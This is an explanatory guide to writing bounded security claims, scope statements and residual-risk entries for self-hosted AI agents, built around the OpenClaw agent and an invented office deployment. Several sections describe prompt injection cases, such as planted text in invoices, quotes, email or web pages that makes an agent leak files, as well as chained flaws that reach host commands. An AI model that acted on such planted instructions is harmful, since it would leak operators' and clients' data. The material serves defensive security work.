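# Security claims for self-hosted AI agents: stating the risk that remains and deciding when to allow public access

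## What self-hosted AI agents are and what a security claim says about them

A self-hosted AI agent is a program that people install on their own laptop, home server or rented machine to let a large language model take actions there, such as running shell commands, changing files, browsing the web and sending messages. A chatbot, by contrast, only returns text for a person to act on. The agent's operator is the person or organisation that installs, configures and runs it, and is often also its only user.

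The best-known example is OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. According to his post introducing the OpenClaw name, the agent began as a weekend project called "WhatsApp Relay", became Clawd in November 2025, and needed a new name when Anthropic's lawyers objected to the pun on Claude. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) write in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* that it was released as Clawdbot and renamed twice in January 2026, first to Moltbot and then, on January 29, to OpenClaw. Version 2.0, numbered 2026.8.1, followed on August 30.

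A security claim is a developer's statement of what the software protects and from whom. Following a single request through an agent shows why such claims are hard to get right.

### One request through OpenClaw

Suppose an operator sends OpenClaw a WhatsApp message asking it to find the March invoice and email it to the accountant. Suwansathit and colleagues divide OpenClaw into seven parts, and this request can involve all of them.

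The channel system, a set of adapters for chat platforms, receives the message, checks the sender against a list of allowed senders and passes it to the Gateway, the central process that brokers every connection. The Gateway queues messages so that two in the same conversation do not interfere with each other. The agent runtime then assembles the text for the model. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the system prompt combines a base prompt, the instructions of installed skills, context files and any settings for that run. A skill is an add-on that consists mostly of written instructions for a task. The plug-ins and skills system loads skills and third-party code. The memory system adds the earlier conversation. All of this text goes to the model provider, usually a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, though an operator can run a model on her own hardware instead.

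The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with particular arguments, which here might be a file search. The runtime checks that the arguments have the right form, then either runs the call itself, as with file reads and web fetches, or forwards it through the Gateway to the local execution process on the operator's machine. For a shell command, that process checks an allowlist and whether the command has approval, then runs it. The command runs inside a Docker container if the sandbox is on, and otherwise directly on the host, with full access to files and processes. The result goes back to the model, which selects the next tool (email, in this case), and the loop repeats until there is a reply to send to WhatsApp.

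The check on arguments covers only their form. If the invoice folder holds a document with a planted instruction, the model reads that instruction in the same stream of text as the operator's message, and a resulting tool call looks like any other. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the runtime has no basis for telling the two apart. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the general problem as a blurring of the line between data and code.

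*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) traces the security risk to a combination of four properties, each manageable alone: the agent takes in untrusted content, continues a task without stopping to ask, accepts extensions, and holds real privileges on the machine. An agent with all four that reads a web page containing malicious instructions may send out a password file, whereas a chatbot that reads the same page may give a bad answer.

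"Self-hosted" also covers less than the word suggests. Unless the operator also runs the model, every assembled prompt goes to a model provider, including the text of the invoice if the agent opened the file. Steinberger's post contrasted OpenClaw with assistants that keep their users' data on someone else's servers, using the slogan "Your infrastructure. Your keys. Your data." That slogan is a security claim too, and it leaves out the condition that the operator runs the model.

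### What the operator takes over

The vendor of a hosted assistant runs the servers, installs each fix once for all its customers and protects the perimeter of its own network. The developer of a self-hosted agent can only publish a fix, so each operator has to notice the release, install it and restart the program. Operators must do this often. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 advisories (notices of a vulnerability and the versions it affects) that researchers filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026.

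The operator also takes over configuration, deciding which network address the Gateway listens on, how clients log in, who may message the agent, which tools it may use without asking, and who else on the machine can read the folder that holds its credentials and transcripts. Network protection becomes the operator's job too, and even a careful operator can get it wrong. OpenClaw warns in its security guide that Docker routes the ports it publishes through its own forwarding rules, so the host's ordinary firewall rules may not cover them. An operator can follow the advice to put a firewall in front of the agent and wrongly believe the port is closed.

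Many operators are not professional administrators. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes a growing number of students and office workers who often lack the expertise to recognise an attack. A researcher who spoke to Fortune (2026) thought most average users were unlikely to fully understand the security problems, even though OpenClaw documents them. A security claim that holds only on a well-administered server will therefore mislead many of its readers, even if it is accurate.

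Self-hosting also has security advantages, though each one helps only if the operator uses it. An operator can keep the service off the network entirely, read the source code and choose the model. Customers of a hosted assistant usually can't do any of these. TechSpot saw this ownership as OpenClaw's remaining advantage over agents built into apps that people already pay for.

### The terms of a claim

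Six terms come up again and again in security claims about agents. The examples stay with the invoice where they can.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A statement of which attackers, abilities and assets a security claim takes into account | OpenClaw assumes one trusted operator per Gateway and makes no promise to shield hostile users of a shared Gateway from one another |
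| Trust boundary | A line in a system across which the software must check requests or data, because the two sides do not deserve equal trust | The point where the WhatsApp message enters and the adapter looks up its sender |
| Attack surface | All the points at which an attacker can supply input to a system or act on it | The chat channels, the Gateway's network port, an installed skill, a web page that the agent opens |
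| Sandbox | A mechanism that restricts which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach | A container that holds the invoice folder and nothing else from the disk |
| Prompt injection | Text that reaches a model and makes it follow an attacker's instructions | A sentence in a supplier's invoice that gets the agent to send other files along |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after the stated protections are in place | With the container on, the same sentence can still misdirect the invoices inside it |

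A sandbox limits what a misled agent can access, but it doesn't keep the model from being misled. OpenClaw describes prompt injection as unsolved and system prompt instructions as soft guidance. It relies on tool policy, approvals, sandboxing and lists of allowed senders for hard enforcement, but says operators can switch these off.

Li and colleagues use the term "harmful misoperation" for cases where an agent misreads a vague request and deletes the wrong files or sends a record to the wrong person. A threat model doesn't cover this harm because there is no attacker. But a user who has read that the agent is "safe" will reasonably assume that it won't delete her photographs.

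### Three meanings of public deployment

"Publicly deployed" may mean that anyone can download an agent's code, that the service accepts connections from the internet, or that strangers can give the agent instructions. A tool can be ready for one of these conditions but not for another.

OpenClaw's code is public, and it had over 100,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub when the project took its present name. Publishing code calls for sensible default settings and accurate documentation, but it does not give strangers access to anyone's agent. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the Gateway listens by default on loopback, a network address reachable only from the same machine. It also fails closed, meaning it refuses connections when no valid login method is in place. Software with these defaults may be fit for public download.

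OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* lists five ways to reach the Gateway, from loopback plus an encrypted tunnel to the public internet, which it labels "Rare, high-risk deployments". For public access, it requires an identity-aware proxy (a server that logs users in before it forwards anything), encryption, rate limits, strict allowlists and sandboxing for all sessions except the main one. Forwarding a port directly to the Gateway skips the proxy, and the runbook advises against it.

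A service can be reachable from the internet and still have only one user, as when an operator logs in to her own agent through such a proxy while traveling. An agent can also take instructions from strangers even though its Gateway listens only on loopback. Some chat adapters fetch messages from the platform themselves, so if the operator sets the agent's direct-message policy to "open", anyone on the platform can give it instructions. This second case is easier to overlook because a scan of the machine for exposed ports would not reveal it.

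By default, OpenClaw uses pairing for direct messages. An unknown sender receives a short code, and the agent ignores the message until the operator approves. Approval only determines who may trigger the agent. According to OpenClaw, it does not make the sender a separate security boundary on the host. Everyone who can message a tool-enabled agent can direct the same tools, which use the same files and credentials. Good login and encryption can therefore make an agent ready for the internet but still unsuitable for opening to strangers. The question has become more pressing with version 2.0, which added shared sessions where an administrator can grant others anything from read-only access to full participation. TechSpot noted that sandboxing remained off by default. The people in a shared session are guests, not strangers, but a developer who wrote a security claim for a single owner has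 to recheck it.

Even when only the owner can message the agent, strangers' text reaches the model through web pages, emails and attachments. An agent that is private in all three senses therefore still needs a defense against prompt injection.

### Six parts of a bounded claim

"Runs safely in a sandbox" is an absolute claim, meaning a security statement with no stated conditions. It doesn't specify an attacker or what the sandbox protects, so the developer can dismiss any counterexample as something the claim never meant, and nobody can show that it is false. It would also misdescribe OpenClaw's default installation, where the sandbox is opt-in. If an operator fills in the container settings but leaves sandbox mode off, commands still run on the host. OpenClaw's built-in audit command checks for this mismatch.

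A bounded claim states its version, configuration, attacker, protected asset, exceptions and evidence. Here is the same sentence rewritten for an invented agent, with invented test results:

> This claim applies to version 4.2 on Linux, with sandbox mode on for every session and only the workspace folder mounted. In this setup, the sandbox stops anyone who can send the agent text, but has no account on the machine, from using the agent's shell tool to read or change files outside that folder. The claim does not cover files inside the folder, data the agent sends over the network, tools and plugins that run outside the container, flaws in Docker or the Linux kernel, or the agent's own mistakes. Our release tests on October 1, 2026 made 60 attempts to reach files outside the folder, and all failed, but nobody outside the project has repeated the tests.

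The claim names a version because the next release will contain code that these tests did not cover. It states the configuration so that an operator can compare it with her own settings and check whether the claim applies to her machine. The attacker clause excludes anyone with an account on the host. This is a common and defensible choice, and OpenClaw likewise treats anyone who can edit its configuration as a trusted operator. The asset is limited to the files outside one folder, so it does not include the operator's email account.

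The exceptions are the longest part of the claim, and they state the residual risk. The exception about network data matters most in practice, because a misled agent would leak the files it is allowed to read through egress, the traffic that leaves the sandbox. The evidence is rather thin, since it consists of 60 attempts by the developer's own team, but it is still worth reporting so that readers can decide how much to discount it.

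A landing page doesn't need to include a whole paragraph like this. It can say "Optional sandbox for shell commands (what it covers)" in one line, with the words in parentheses linking to the full claim. That line is true, but it is less persuasive than "safely" because "safely" implied things that nobody had checked.

### Who reads the claim

The operator first needs to know which version and configuration the claim covers, ideally with a command that compares them with her installation. OpenClaw's audit command partly does this by flagging known risky settings. The operator also needs the exceptions explained in words that someone who has never configured a container can understand.

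A vulnerability researcher looks at the attacker and the asset in a security claim, because they determine whether a finding breaks it. OpenClaw publishes a list of the kinds of reports it usually closes without action unless the reporter demonstrates that a real boundary failed. Researchers may disagree with the list, but they can check it before they spend time on a finding that OpenClaw would probably close.

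A buyer, such as a company choosing an agent for its staff, mainly needs to establish whether the claim covers the intended use. OpenClaw considers it acceptable for a company team to share one agent if everyone who uses it belongs to the same trust boundary and the agent does only business work. It tells the company to run that agent on a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container with its own accounts. Letting customers message the agent would fall outside these conditions. The buyer will also want to know who ran the tests.

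A regulator needs to know which kind of public deployment a security claim addresses, because each kind puts different people at risk. In March 2026 Chinese authorities restricted state-run enterprises and government agencies from running OpenClaw on office computers. That restriction concerns where people install the software, so evidence about the safety of internet-facing servers would hardly bear on it. After an incident, the regulator also has to compare what the developer promised with what happened, so the claim needs a date, a version number and a named configuration.

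## Saying who and what the security claim covers

The attacker clause of a bounded claim depends on an earlier decision about whom the software trusts. Developers record that decision in a scope statement, which applies to every security claim the project makes. Without one, readers make their own assumptions, and a company administrator will assume something different from a hobbyist.

### Writing the statement

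The developer first lists everyone who can influence what the agent does. For the agent that finds and emails invoices, the list includes the operator, other people with accounts on her machine, colleagues who may message the agent, the people who wrote the installed plug-ins, and the supplier who wrote the invoice. The model belongs on the list too, because text in the invoice can steer it.

The developer then sorts these parties into trusted and untrusted. Trusting a party here means that the software does not try to defend against them. The developer has little choice but to trust anyone who can edit the configuration, since that person can turn off the other protections. Suppliers have to be untrusted because anyone can send an invoice.

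The statement should next describe the supported arrangement, meaning how many people may share one installation and what they must have in common. It should then list unsupported arrangements. The list can't be complete, but it should include the ones that users are likely to try, such as letting customers message the agent, and offer an alternative.

Here is a scope statement for the invented agent whose sandbox claim appeared earlier:

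> In version 4.2, we trust the operators, anyone who can edit the configuration, and every plug-in an operator installs. We do not trust anyone else who messages the agent, anyone who writes content the agent reads, or the model's own output. We support one operator, or a team whose members would be willing to share all of the agent's files and accounts with each other. We do not support customers, strangers or rival teams on one installation. Each of those groups needs its own installation on its own machine.

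The condition about files and accounts defines "team" in a way readers can check. "Users who trust each other" would be vaguer, since colleagues may trust each other with invoices but not with medical letters.

### OpenClaw's trust model

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* allows one trust boundary per Gateway, containing a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. People who may attack one another need separate Gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. A company that hosts OpenClaw for several customers should run one isolated Gateway for each.

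OpenClaw treats anyone who can edit the Gateway's configuration or stored state as a trusted operator, and anyone who logs in as an operator is trusted across the whole Gateway. Named roles can limit what each teammate's connections do, but OpenClaw describes them as guardrails for collaboration. They don't isolate tenants, meaning customers or groups who share a system but shouldn't see each other's data.

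The Gateway uses a session key to match each message to its conversation, but the key doesn't control who can read that conversation. Two colleagues with separate conversations may therefore wrongly believe that their conversations are private. By default, any agent that has tools and runs outside the sandbox can list, read and search every session on the Gateway, including other users' transcripts. Sandboxing one colleague's session limits what that session can look up, but agents outside the sandbox can still read her transcript.

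An earlier OpenClaw security guide described a narrower default, in which the same tools were limited to the current session and any sessions it had started. That guide assumed a personal assistant with one trusted operator, while the newer page explicitly includes teams. A team that upgraded without setting its own limit may have opened its transcripts to all its members. Scope statements therefore need a version number, just as bounded claims do.

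### Controls that look like boundaries

OpenClaw publishes a table that gives the purpose of nine controls and a common misreading of each. Maintainers use it to sort vulnerability reports, but operators can learn from it too. Seven of the rows appear below in plainer words. A "node" is another device, such as a Mac, that the operator has paired with the Gateway so the agent can run commands on it.

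| Control | What it does | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway login | Checks who is calling the Gateway | The Gateway is insecure unless every message carries its own signature |
| Session key | Selects a conversation | The key keeps one user out of another's data |
| Guardrails on prompts and content | Make it less likely that text will misdirect the model | A successful prompt injection proves that someone got past the login |
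| Running scripts in the browser | Gives operators a capability they chose to enable | Any way to run a script is a vulnerability |
| Shell shortcut in the terminal interface | Runs a command that the operator typed locally | The shortcut lets a remote attacker inject commands |
| Node pairing | Gives operators remote control of a paired device | Remote control of a device amounts to access for untrusted users |
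| Session tools | Reach every session on the Gateway by default | This reach breaks the isolation between tenants |

The other two rows cover ways to pair a node without manual approval. In one, which is on by default, the Gateway connects to the device over SSH, an encrypted remote-login protocol, and approves the pairing only if the device's key matches exactly.

Most of these misreadings lead a researcher to spend some time on a report that OpenClaw will close. The two misreadings about sessions can harm an operator, because she may keep her personal correspondence on a Gateway that her colleagues also use.

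OpenClaw has itself added to the confusion. A draft of its threat model dated February 4 (OpenClaw, 2026) contains a diagram that labels "Session Isolation" as a trust boundary and lists the session key inside it. The diagram could easily lead an operator to the belief identified as a mistake in the newer table. The word "boundary" should mean the same thing in all of a project's documents.

Command approvals help an operator catch a command she didn't intend, but OpenClaw doesn't claim that they will contain a hostile user. By default, the agent runs commands on the host without asking for approval.

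### What OpenClaw does not count as a vulnerability

The same page lists ten kinds of finding as "not vulnerabilities by design". Four, such as one operator being able to read another's chat history on a shared Gateway, assume a setup that OpenClaw doesn't support. Three concern node pairing. Two have no real target, such as a missing browser-security header on a Gateway that only its own machine can reach. The remaining kind is prompt injection that doesn't bypass a tool policy, login or sandbox.

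OpenClaw's earlier guide had eight entries. In the two new ones, OpenClaw defends features that are on by default, namely pairing over SSH and the wide reach of the session tools. It gives a detailed enough reason for the SSH entry that a researcher can judge whether it holds. Any project that keeps such a list should explain its entries in similar detail, or the list can become a way to excuse each new default.

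Under the prompt injection entry, fewer attacks count as vulnerabilities when the operator has fewer protections on. Suppose the planted sentence in the supplier's invoice makes the agent read a private file elsewhere on the disk. If the operator had turned the sandbox on and the agent got around it, the attack crossed a boundary and the report is in scope. If she had left the sandbox off, the agent read the file with its ordinary permissions, and OpenClaw can close the report.

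OpenClaw's *Security Policy*, the SECURITY.md file in its code repository, originally excluded "Prompt injection attacks" without qualification. Read literally, that included an injection that broke out of the sandbox. A later version narrowed the exclusion to attacks that use only prompt injection and don't bypass any policy, login or sandbox, which matches the trust model page.

An advisory from May 5 shows where the narrower exclusion ends. A guard meant to stop the model from making lasting changes to protected settings was incomplete. Only the owner could reach the vulnerable function, but OpenClaw (2026) rated the flaw high severity because the model "is not a trusted principal". In other words, OpenClaw had promised to maintain a boundary between the model and the operator's settings, so a failure there counted as a security flaw even though no outsider had logged in.

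OpenClaw's SECURITY.md also excludes attacks that require write access to the agent's configuration or memory files, as well as public internet exposure, which the project warns against. The project treats plug-ins as trusted code, so it is expected behaviour for an installed plug-in to read files or run commands on the host. These exclusions are specific, but another rules out using OpenClaw in ways that its documentation recommends against. To know what that covers, an operator would have to read all the documentation and check it again after each release.

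### The dispute over prompt injection

The first argument for a narrow scope is the maintainers' workload. Researchers filed those 470 advisories in about two and a half months, and the early version of OpenClaw's policy called the project "a labor of love" with no budget for paid reports. A report that another sentence misled the model usually doesn't identify faulty code that maintainers can fix. If the misled model also got past the sandbox, they have something to repair. The exclusion steers researchers toward failures of that kind and makes clear to users what OpenClaw does not promise.

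The policy names Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, as the person in charge of security and trust. OpenClaw also credits him as a co-author of the change that added the threat model. The February draft puts nothing out of scope. It rates the residual risk from direct prompt injection, where the attacker messages the agent, as critical, because the software detects suspicious text but doesn't block it. OpenClaw invites anyone to propose additions to the threat model through a channel separate from vulnerability reports, so a researcher can submit a new attack scenario even if it crosses no boundary.

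Outside researchers also treat the risk as serious. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, rates prompt injection through messaging channels as critical. MITRE (2026), the American non-profit that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, found prompt injection among the common techniques in its OpenClaw investigations. These included indirect prompt injection, where the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads.

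An example from a security vendor shows how someone could object to the reporting policy, though these ratings are not themselves objections. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes a user who asks the agent to research a topic and write social media posts about it. Hidden instructions in a search result could make the agent read secrets and publish them in the posts. Because the user has allowed the agent to search, read files and post, the attack doesn't bypass any restrictions, and the leak would not count as a vulnerability under OpenClaw's rules.

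Critics can also cite OpenClaw's own statement that "Most failures here are not exotic exploits" but cases where someone messaged the agent and it did what they asked. If the sender was allowed to message the agent and the agent used only tools it was allowed to use, there was no bypass. The exclusion may therefore cover much of the harm that users are most likely to suffer. A report that maintainers close as no-action normally leads to no advisory, so a buyer who compares agents by their advisories won't see these cases.

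I think both sides are right, but about different documents. Researchers read a reporting policy to learn which findings the maintainers will act on, so it can reasonably leave out problems that no patch will fix. Users read a security claim to learn what might happen to them, and they lose the same files whether or not anyone calls the cause a vulnerability. Leaving those problems out becomes misleading when a developer answers a user who asked whether the agent is safe by citing the reporting policy.

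### A test for an honest exclusion

An exclusion is honest if it meets three conditions:

- It appears where the user decides to install the software.
- The default setup respects it, so that a user who accepts the defaults doesn't land unprotected in the excluded situation.
- The developer still lists the excluded risk as a residual risk.

A notice can't inform users' decision to install if they discover it only after an incident. If the default settings put users in the excluded situation, the developer is disclaiming the result of their own choice. Readers will also assume that somebody has dealt with any risk missing from the list.

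OpenClaw states fairly clearly that its security claim excludes hostile users on a shared Gateway. A 2026 version of its setup program asks users to confirm that the agent is "personal-by-default" and that "shared/multi-user use requires lock-down". The preset answer is no, and setup stops unless the user changes it. This wording came from a change to OpenClaw's docs and setup code, and it replaced a confirmation that the agent was "powerful and inherently risky", which didn't specify the risk.

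The defaults also mostly fit this exclusion, since loopback and pairing keep most strangers out and the agent accepts only groups on its allowlist. OpenClaw's *Security* documents exceptions in a few workspace channels, such as ClickClack, where the agent trusts every member by default. An operator who adds the agent to a large workspace on one of these channels could therefore leave the supported arrangement without changing a setting. OpenClaw discloses the remaining risk on its trust model page, which explains that everyone who can message an agent shares its tools.

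The prompt injection exclusion is disclosed less prominently. Someone who installs the agent only for herself can truthfully accept the confirmation about sharing, which doesn't mention the exclusion that affects her most. The notice above the confirmation includes advice to keep secrets where the agent can't reach them and to use the strongest available model, but the exclusion is in SECURITY.md and in a fold-out list on the trust model page. OpenClaw opens one version of its security landing page with the scope statement and another with the assurance that it "ships with conservative defaults". Neither introduction mentions that prompt injection alone doesn't count as a vulnerability.

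The defaults aren't consistent with this exclusion either. The sandbox is off, which OpenClaw describes as expected in a model with one trusted operator. That is reasonable for hostile users, because the only user is the owner, but it doesn't address prompt injection, which can reach even a private agent through a web page or an email. The draft threat model recommended sandboxing by default in February, but OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* still describes it as opt-in. One version of the quick-start setup reduced the exposure by giving new local installations a "messaging" tool profile, which OpenClaw elsewhere recommends as a tight policy.

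OpenClaw meets the condition about residual risk. It rates direct injection as critical. It also rates indirect injection as high and explains that the model may ignore the markers that label outside text as untrusted.

OpenClaw could fix the placement with a second confirmation during setup:

> Text in web pages, emails and files can make this agent act against you. If the sandbox is off, the agent can then use any file or program your account can use, and we do not treat that as a bug.

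Fixing the default is harder because the standard sandbox needs Docker, which many non-technical users don't have, and by default it keeps the agent's tools away from the operator's own workspace. That restriction is a real drawback for an assistant meant to work with its owner's files. If OpenClaw doesn't want to turn the sandbox on for everyone, the setup program could describe this drawback next to the risk and require the user to choose.

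## Listing the attack surface and the risks that remain

An excluded risk still has to appear in the developer's list of residual risks. To avoid missing anything important, the developer starts with an inventory of the attack surface, with one row for each interface (a point where text, commands or data enter or leave the agent). Each row records who can reach the interface, what they can do there, which protection applies, and what risk remains when that protection works as designed.

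### An inventory for a small office

Suppose a five-person architecture practice runs version 4.2 of the invented agent on a small Linux server. The office manager installed it and is its operator. All five staff give it instructions through the team chat. It reads and answers email in the shared mailbox, browses the web, and runs commands in a container with access to one folder of drawings, quotes and invoices. A plug-in connects it to the accounting program.

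These details matter because the same interface can be harmless in one installation and dangerous in another. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ties the severity of a risk to whether several people share the agent, whether outsiders can reach it through external channels, whether third-party skills are on, and whether it has access to sensitive accounts or logged-in browser sessions. The office's installation is on the riskier side of nearly all of these, including third-party skills, because its plug-in raises much the same concern.

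| Interface | Who can reach it | What they can do there | Protection | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team chat | The five staff | Direct every tool | List of allowed accounts | Anyone who takes over a staff account has the same powers |
| Incoming email | Anyone who knows the address | Put text in front of the model | Labels that mark outside text as untrusted | The model may follow the text anyway |
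| Outgoing email | The model | Send messages and files | Staff approve each new recipient | Harmful messages to people the office already writes to |
| Web browsing | Anyone who writes a page the agent opens | Put text in front of the model and receive what the agent sends | Browser profile with no logged-in accounts | The model may follow the text and send office data to the site |
| Command tool | The model | Run programs | Container with one folder mounted | Damage to that folder, and data leaving over the network |
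| Accounting plug-in | Its author, and anyone who can alter its updates | Use all the agent's rights, outside the container | Office manager approves each update | A harmful change that she doesn't notice |
| Control page | Accounts and programs on the server | Change any setting | Loopback and a login | Anyone who has the login |
| Model provider | The provider's staff and systems | Read all text the agent sends to the model | Contract terms | The office can't check that the provider keeps them |
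| Logs and transcripts | Anyone with access to the server or its backups | Read old emails and replies | File permissions | Backups may lack the same permissions |

The model appears in the second column because the scope statement for version 4.2 treats model output as untrusted. The row for the command tool is brief because the protection a container provides depends on its settings.

A developer who thinks only about incoming attacks will probably leave outgoing email and logs off the list. Li and colleagues divide an agent's work into eight stages, from taking in a message to storing the logs, and give typical failures for each. At the reply stage, secrets can pass into other chats and workflows. At the logging stage, an attacker's text can stay in storage and return in a later session. The paper proposes this framework without testing it, so a developer can use the stages to find missing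 rows but not to judge which failures are common.

The inventory also needs a second pass from a different starting point. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US standards agency NIST, warns that where an analysis starts can bias it and cause it to miss some risks. An analysis can start from attackers, from weaknesses, or from the assets and the harm that might come to them. The office manager might start from the drawings, whose loss would harm the practice most. She would then notice that the agent could overwrite them after a badly worded request from a colleague. The table obscures this risk because it treats each interface as a way in for an attacker.

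### What 470 advisories measure

The developer might look at published flaws to decide which rows deserve the most attention. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University sorted all 470 OpenClaw advisories by the part of the system that contained the flaw. They also defined six stages of an attack, from first access to final harm, and marked the stages at which each part is open to attack. For selected flaws, they compared the code before and after the fix to work out which assumption had failed.

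The advisories came in three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 between January 31 and February 16. Another 150 arrived by the end of February, while OpenClaw was still merging fixes for the first wave. The remaining 247 arrived between March and April 15, as OpenClaw's disclosure process matured and more researchers took part. The paper compares the full set with an earlier snapshot of 190 advisories from February.

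| Part of the system | February snapshot | Full set | Share of full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy (rules for which commands may run) | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch (passing the model's requests to tools) | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plug-in and skill distribution | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
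| Agent context (all text the model reads) | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | 0 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Model provider interface | 0 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Communication between agents | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |

The Gateway also had the most serious findings, with 7 rated critical and 47 high. The container boundary had 2 critical and 14 high. These figures are a good reason to examine both parts closely, but not to rank them by risk.

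An advisory exists only if someone looked for the flaw, reported it, and had the report accepted as a bug. Researchers found 31 more flaws in the command policy between the February snapshot and the full set, but its share of advisories fell from 24.2% to 16.4% because reports about other parts grew faster. These figures are not evidence that the policy became safer or more dangerous.

The count also depends on how developers divide their code. OpenClaw has separate adapters for 15 chat platforms, and Suwansathit and colleagues trace 13 of the channel advisories to one mistake repeated across them. The adapters were supposed to admit only approved senders, but they checked a detail that did not reliably identify the sender. If all the adapters had shared one identity check, the mistake might have produced a single advisory.

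Which reports OpenClaw accepts matters most for the agent context, which has only 11 advisories, because OpenClaw excludes reports that show only prompt injection. The reports that became advisories tend to describe flaws a programmer could fix. In one case, OpenClaw presented instructions from another agent session as if the user had typed them. The study doesn't report how many submissions OpenClaw rejected, so readers can't use it to estimate how many injection problems are missing from the count.

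The paper attributes the low counts for the three parts with the fewest advisories to novelty, not to an absence of risk. It also describes the agent context as the entry point for attacks that no command policy can detect.

Some attacks never produce an advisory, so a developer who looked only at advisories would miss them. The study describes a skill advertised as providing financial data whose only purpose was to put malware on users' machines. It cites this case as an ordinary issue report in OpenClaw's repository.

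For the invented agent, the OpenClaw table is therefore most useful for finding missing rows. The architecture practice has no second agent, but it has something in nearly every other category. The category with 11 advisories includes the mailbox, which anyone can email.

### Why separate flaws understate the risk

The Gateway's 121 advisories still matter to the office manager, even though her control page listens only on loopback. In one case from the study, three OpenClaw flaws, each rated moderate or high, combined into a complete path from the model's tool call to commands on the host machine. The attacker needed no login and did not have to start at the Gateway's network port.

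According to Suwansathit and colleagues, each layer of OpenClaw was built on assumptions about the others that would have been reasonable if there were no attackers. One part relied on another to have restricted a request, and no single check covered the request from start to finish. Throughout the advisories, they found that OpenClaw checked trust separately at each layer, and often at each place in the code where a request arrived, instead of at one shared boundary. Fixing one flaw in a chain blocks that attack path, but another combination of flaws may still work.

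An operator would get little sense of this from a list of three separate flaws. She might see two moderate ratings and decide the updates can wait until the end of the month.

NIST recommends analysing how an attacker could exploit a set of vulnerabilities together, because some become reachable only after the attacker has exploited others. It calls this sequence of events a threat scenario and notes that a scenario also helps communicate the risk to other people. It gives higher priority to a risk that is likely to set off other risks.

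In the architecture practice, a harmful combination can occur even when the container and the approval check both work as designed. Suppose a contractor who regularly exchanges email with the office plants an instruction in a quote. The model follows it, collects the rival contractors' quotes from the project folder and emails them to the dishonest contractor. The message needs no approval because he is already a known recipient.

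Nine interfaces make 36 possible pairs and 84 possible groups of three, too many for anyone to read an entry on each. A more practical method is to choose the few outcomes the office most wants to avoid and work backwards through the interfaces that could produce them. Several of these chains will include the model following text from outside. The developer should put that risk near the top of the list, even though ranking by advisory count would put it near the bottom.

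### Writing a residual-risk entry

The last column of the inventory names each residual risk but doesn't tell the office manager what to do about it. A full entry has seven fields:

- The condition is the situation in which the harm can happen, including the version and settings.
- The consequence is the harm itself and the people it affects.
- The likelihood covers a stated period and gives its basis, such as past incidents, tests or plain judgement.
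- The existing protection is whatever already reduces the risk, along with its known weakness.
- The operator action is a step that the person running the agent can take.
- The owner is the person responsible for the action and for keeping the entry correct.
- The review date is the latest date for checking the entry again, together with any event that should bring the check forward.

Here is a vague entry for the risk from incoming email:

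> AI models can sometimes be influenced by malicious content. Users should exercise caution when connecting external services.

No operator could disagree with this or do much with it. It doesn't identify the external services or explain what a model under such influence might do. The usable version takes more work:

| Field | Entry 1: instructions hidden in incoming email |
|---|---|
| Condition | Version 4.2 reads an email or attachment from outside the office that contains instructions aimed at the agent |
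| Consequence | The agent may change or delete project files, or send their contents to an outside website |
| Likelihood and basis | We expect at least one attempt in the next six months because the address is on the office website. We don't know how often an attempt would succeed, since nobody has tested this model with this mailbox |
| Existing protection | The agent labels outside text as untrusted, but the model can ignore the label |
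| Operator action | Keep payroll files and passwords out of the project folder, and turn off browsing for mailbox tasks |
| Owner | Office manager for the folder and settings; the developer's security lead for the labels |
| Review date | January 15, 2027, or earlier if the office changes the model or the agent's version |

The likelihood field separates the chance of an attempt from the chance that it succeeds, as NIST does. The office has a decent basis for estimating the chance of an attempt but none for estimating the chance of success, and a single rating of "medium" would hide that difference. NIST warns that risk assessments are often imprecise and suggests adding reasons to ratings such as "high". An entry may give the likelihood as unknown if it explains why.

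The other five entries are shorter. Their likelihoods and incidents are invented too.

| Condition and consequence | Likelihood and basis | Existing protection | Operator action | Owner and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry 2.** A known contractor hides instructions in a quote, and the agent sends him his rivals' quotes | Low over the next year; he would have to be dishonest and know about the agent. This is a judgement | None, because staff approve only new recipients | Require approval for all attachments | Office manager; before each tender |
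| **Entry 3.** A colleague gives a vague instruction to clear out old drawings, and the agent deletes current ones | Likely within a year; the agent deleted the wrong files twice in its first two months | Nightly backup, which can lose a day's work | Make finished projects read-only and practise restoring a backup | Office manager; January 15, 2027, or after any loss |
| **Entry 4.** Someone inserts harmful code into a plug-in update, which then reads office files and alters the accounts | Unknown for the next year; one person maintains the plug-in, and no outsider has reviewed it | Office manager approves updates, but she can't read the code | Give the plug-in a read-only accounting login | Office manager; at every update |
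| **Entry 5.** An employee asks the agent about a colleague's salary letter, and the agent finds it in the shared transcripts | High over the next year; any of the five can do this by asking | None, because version 4.2 supports only teams that share everything | Send personnel letters to a mailbox the agent can't read | Practice director; when someone joins or leaves |
| **Entry 6.** The model provider keeps or loses text from client documents, and outsiders read it | Unknown for the next year; the text reaches the provider every day, but the office can't inspect its systems | Contract limits on storage | Keep restricted client documents out of the folder, or run a local model | Practice director; when the contract changes |

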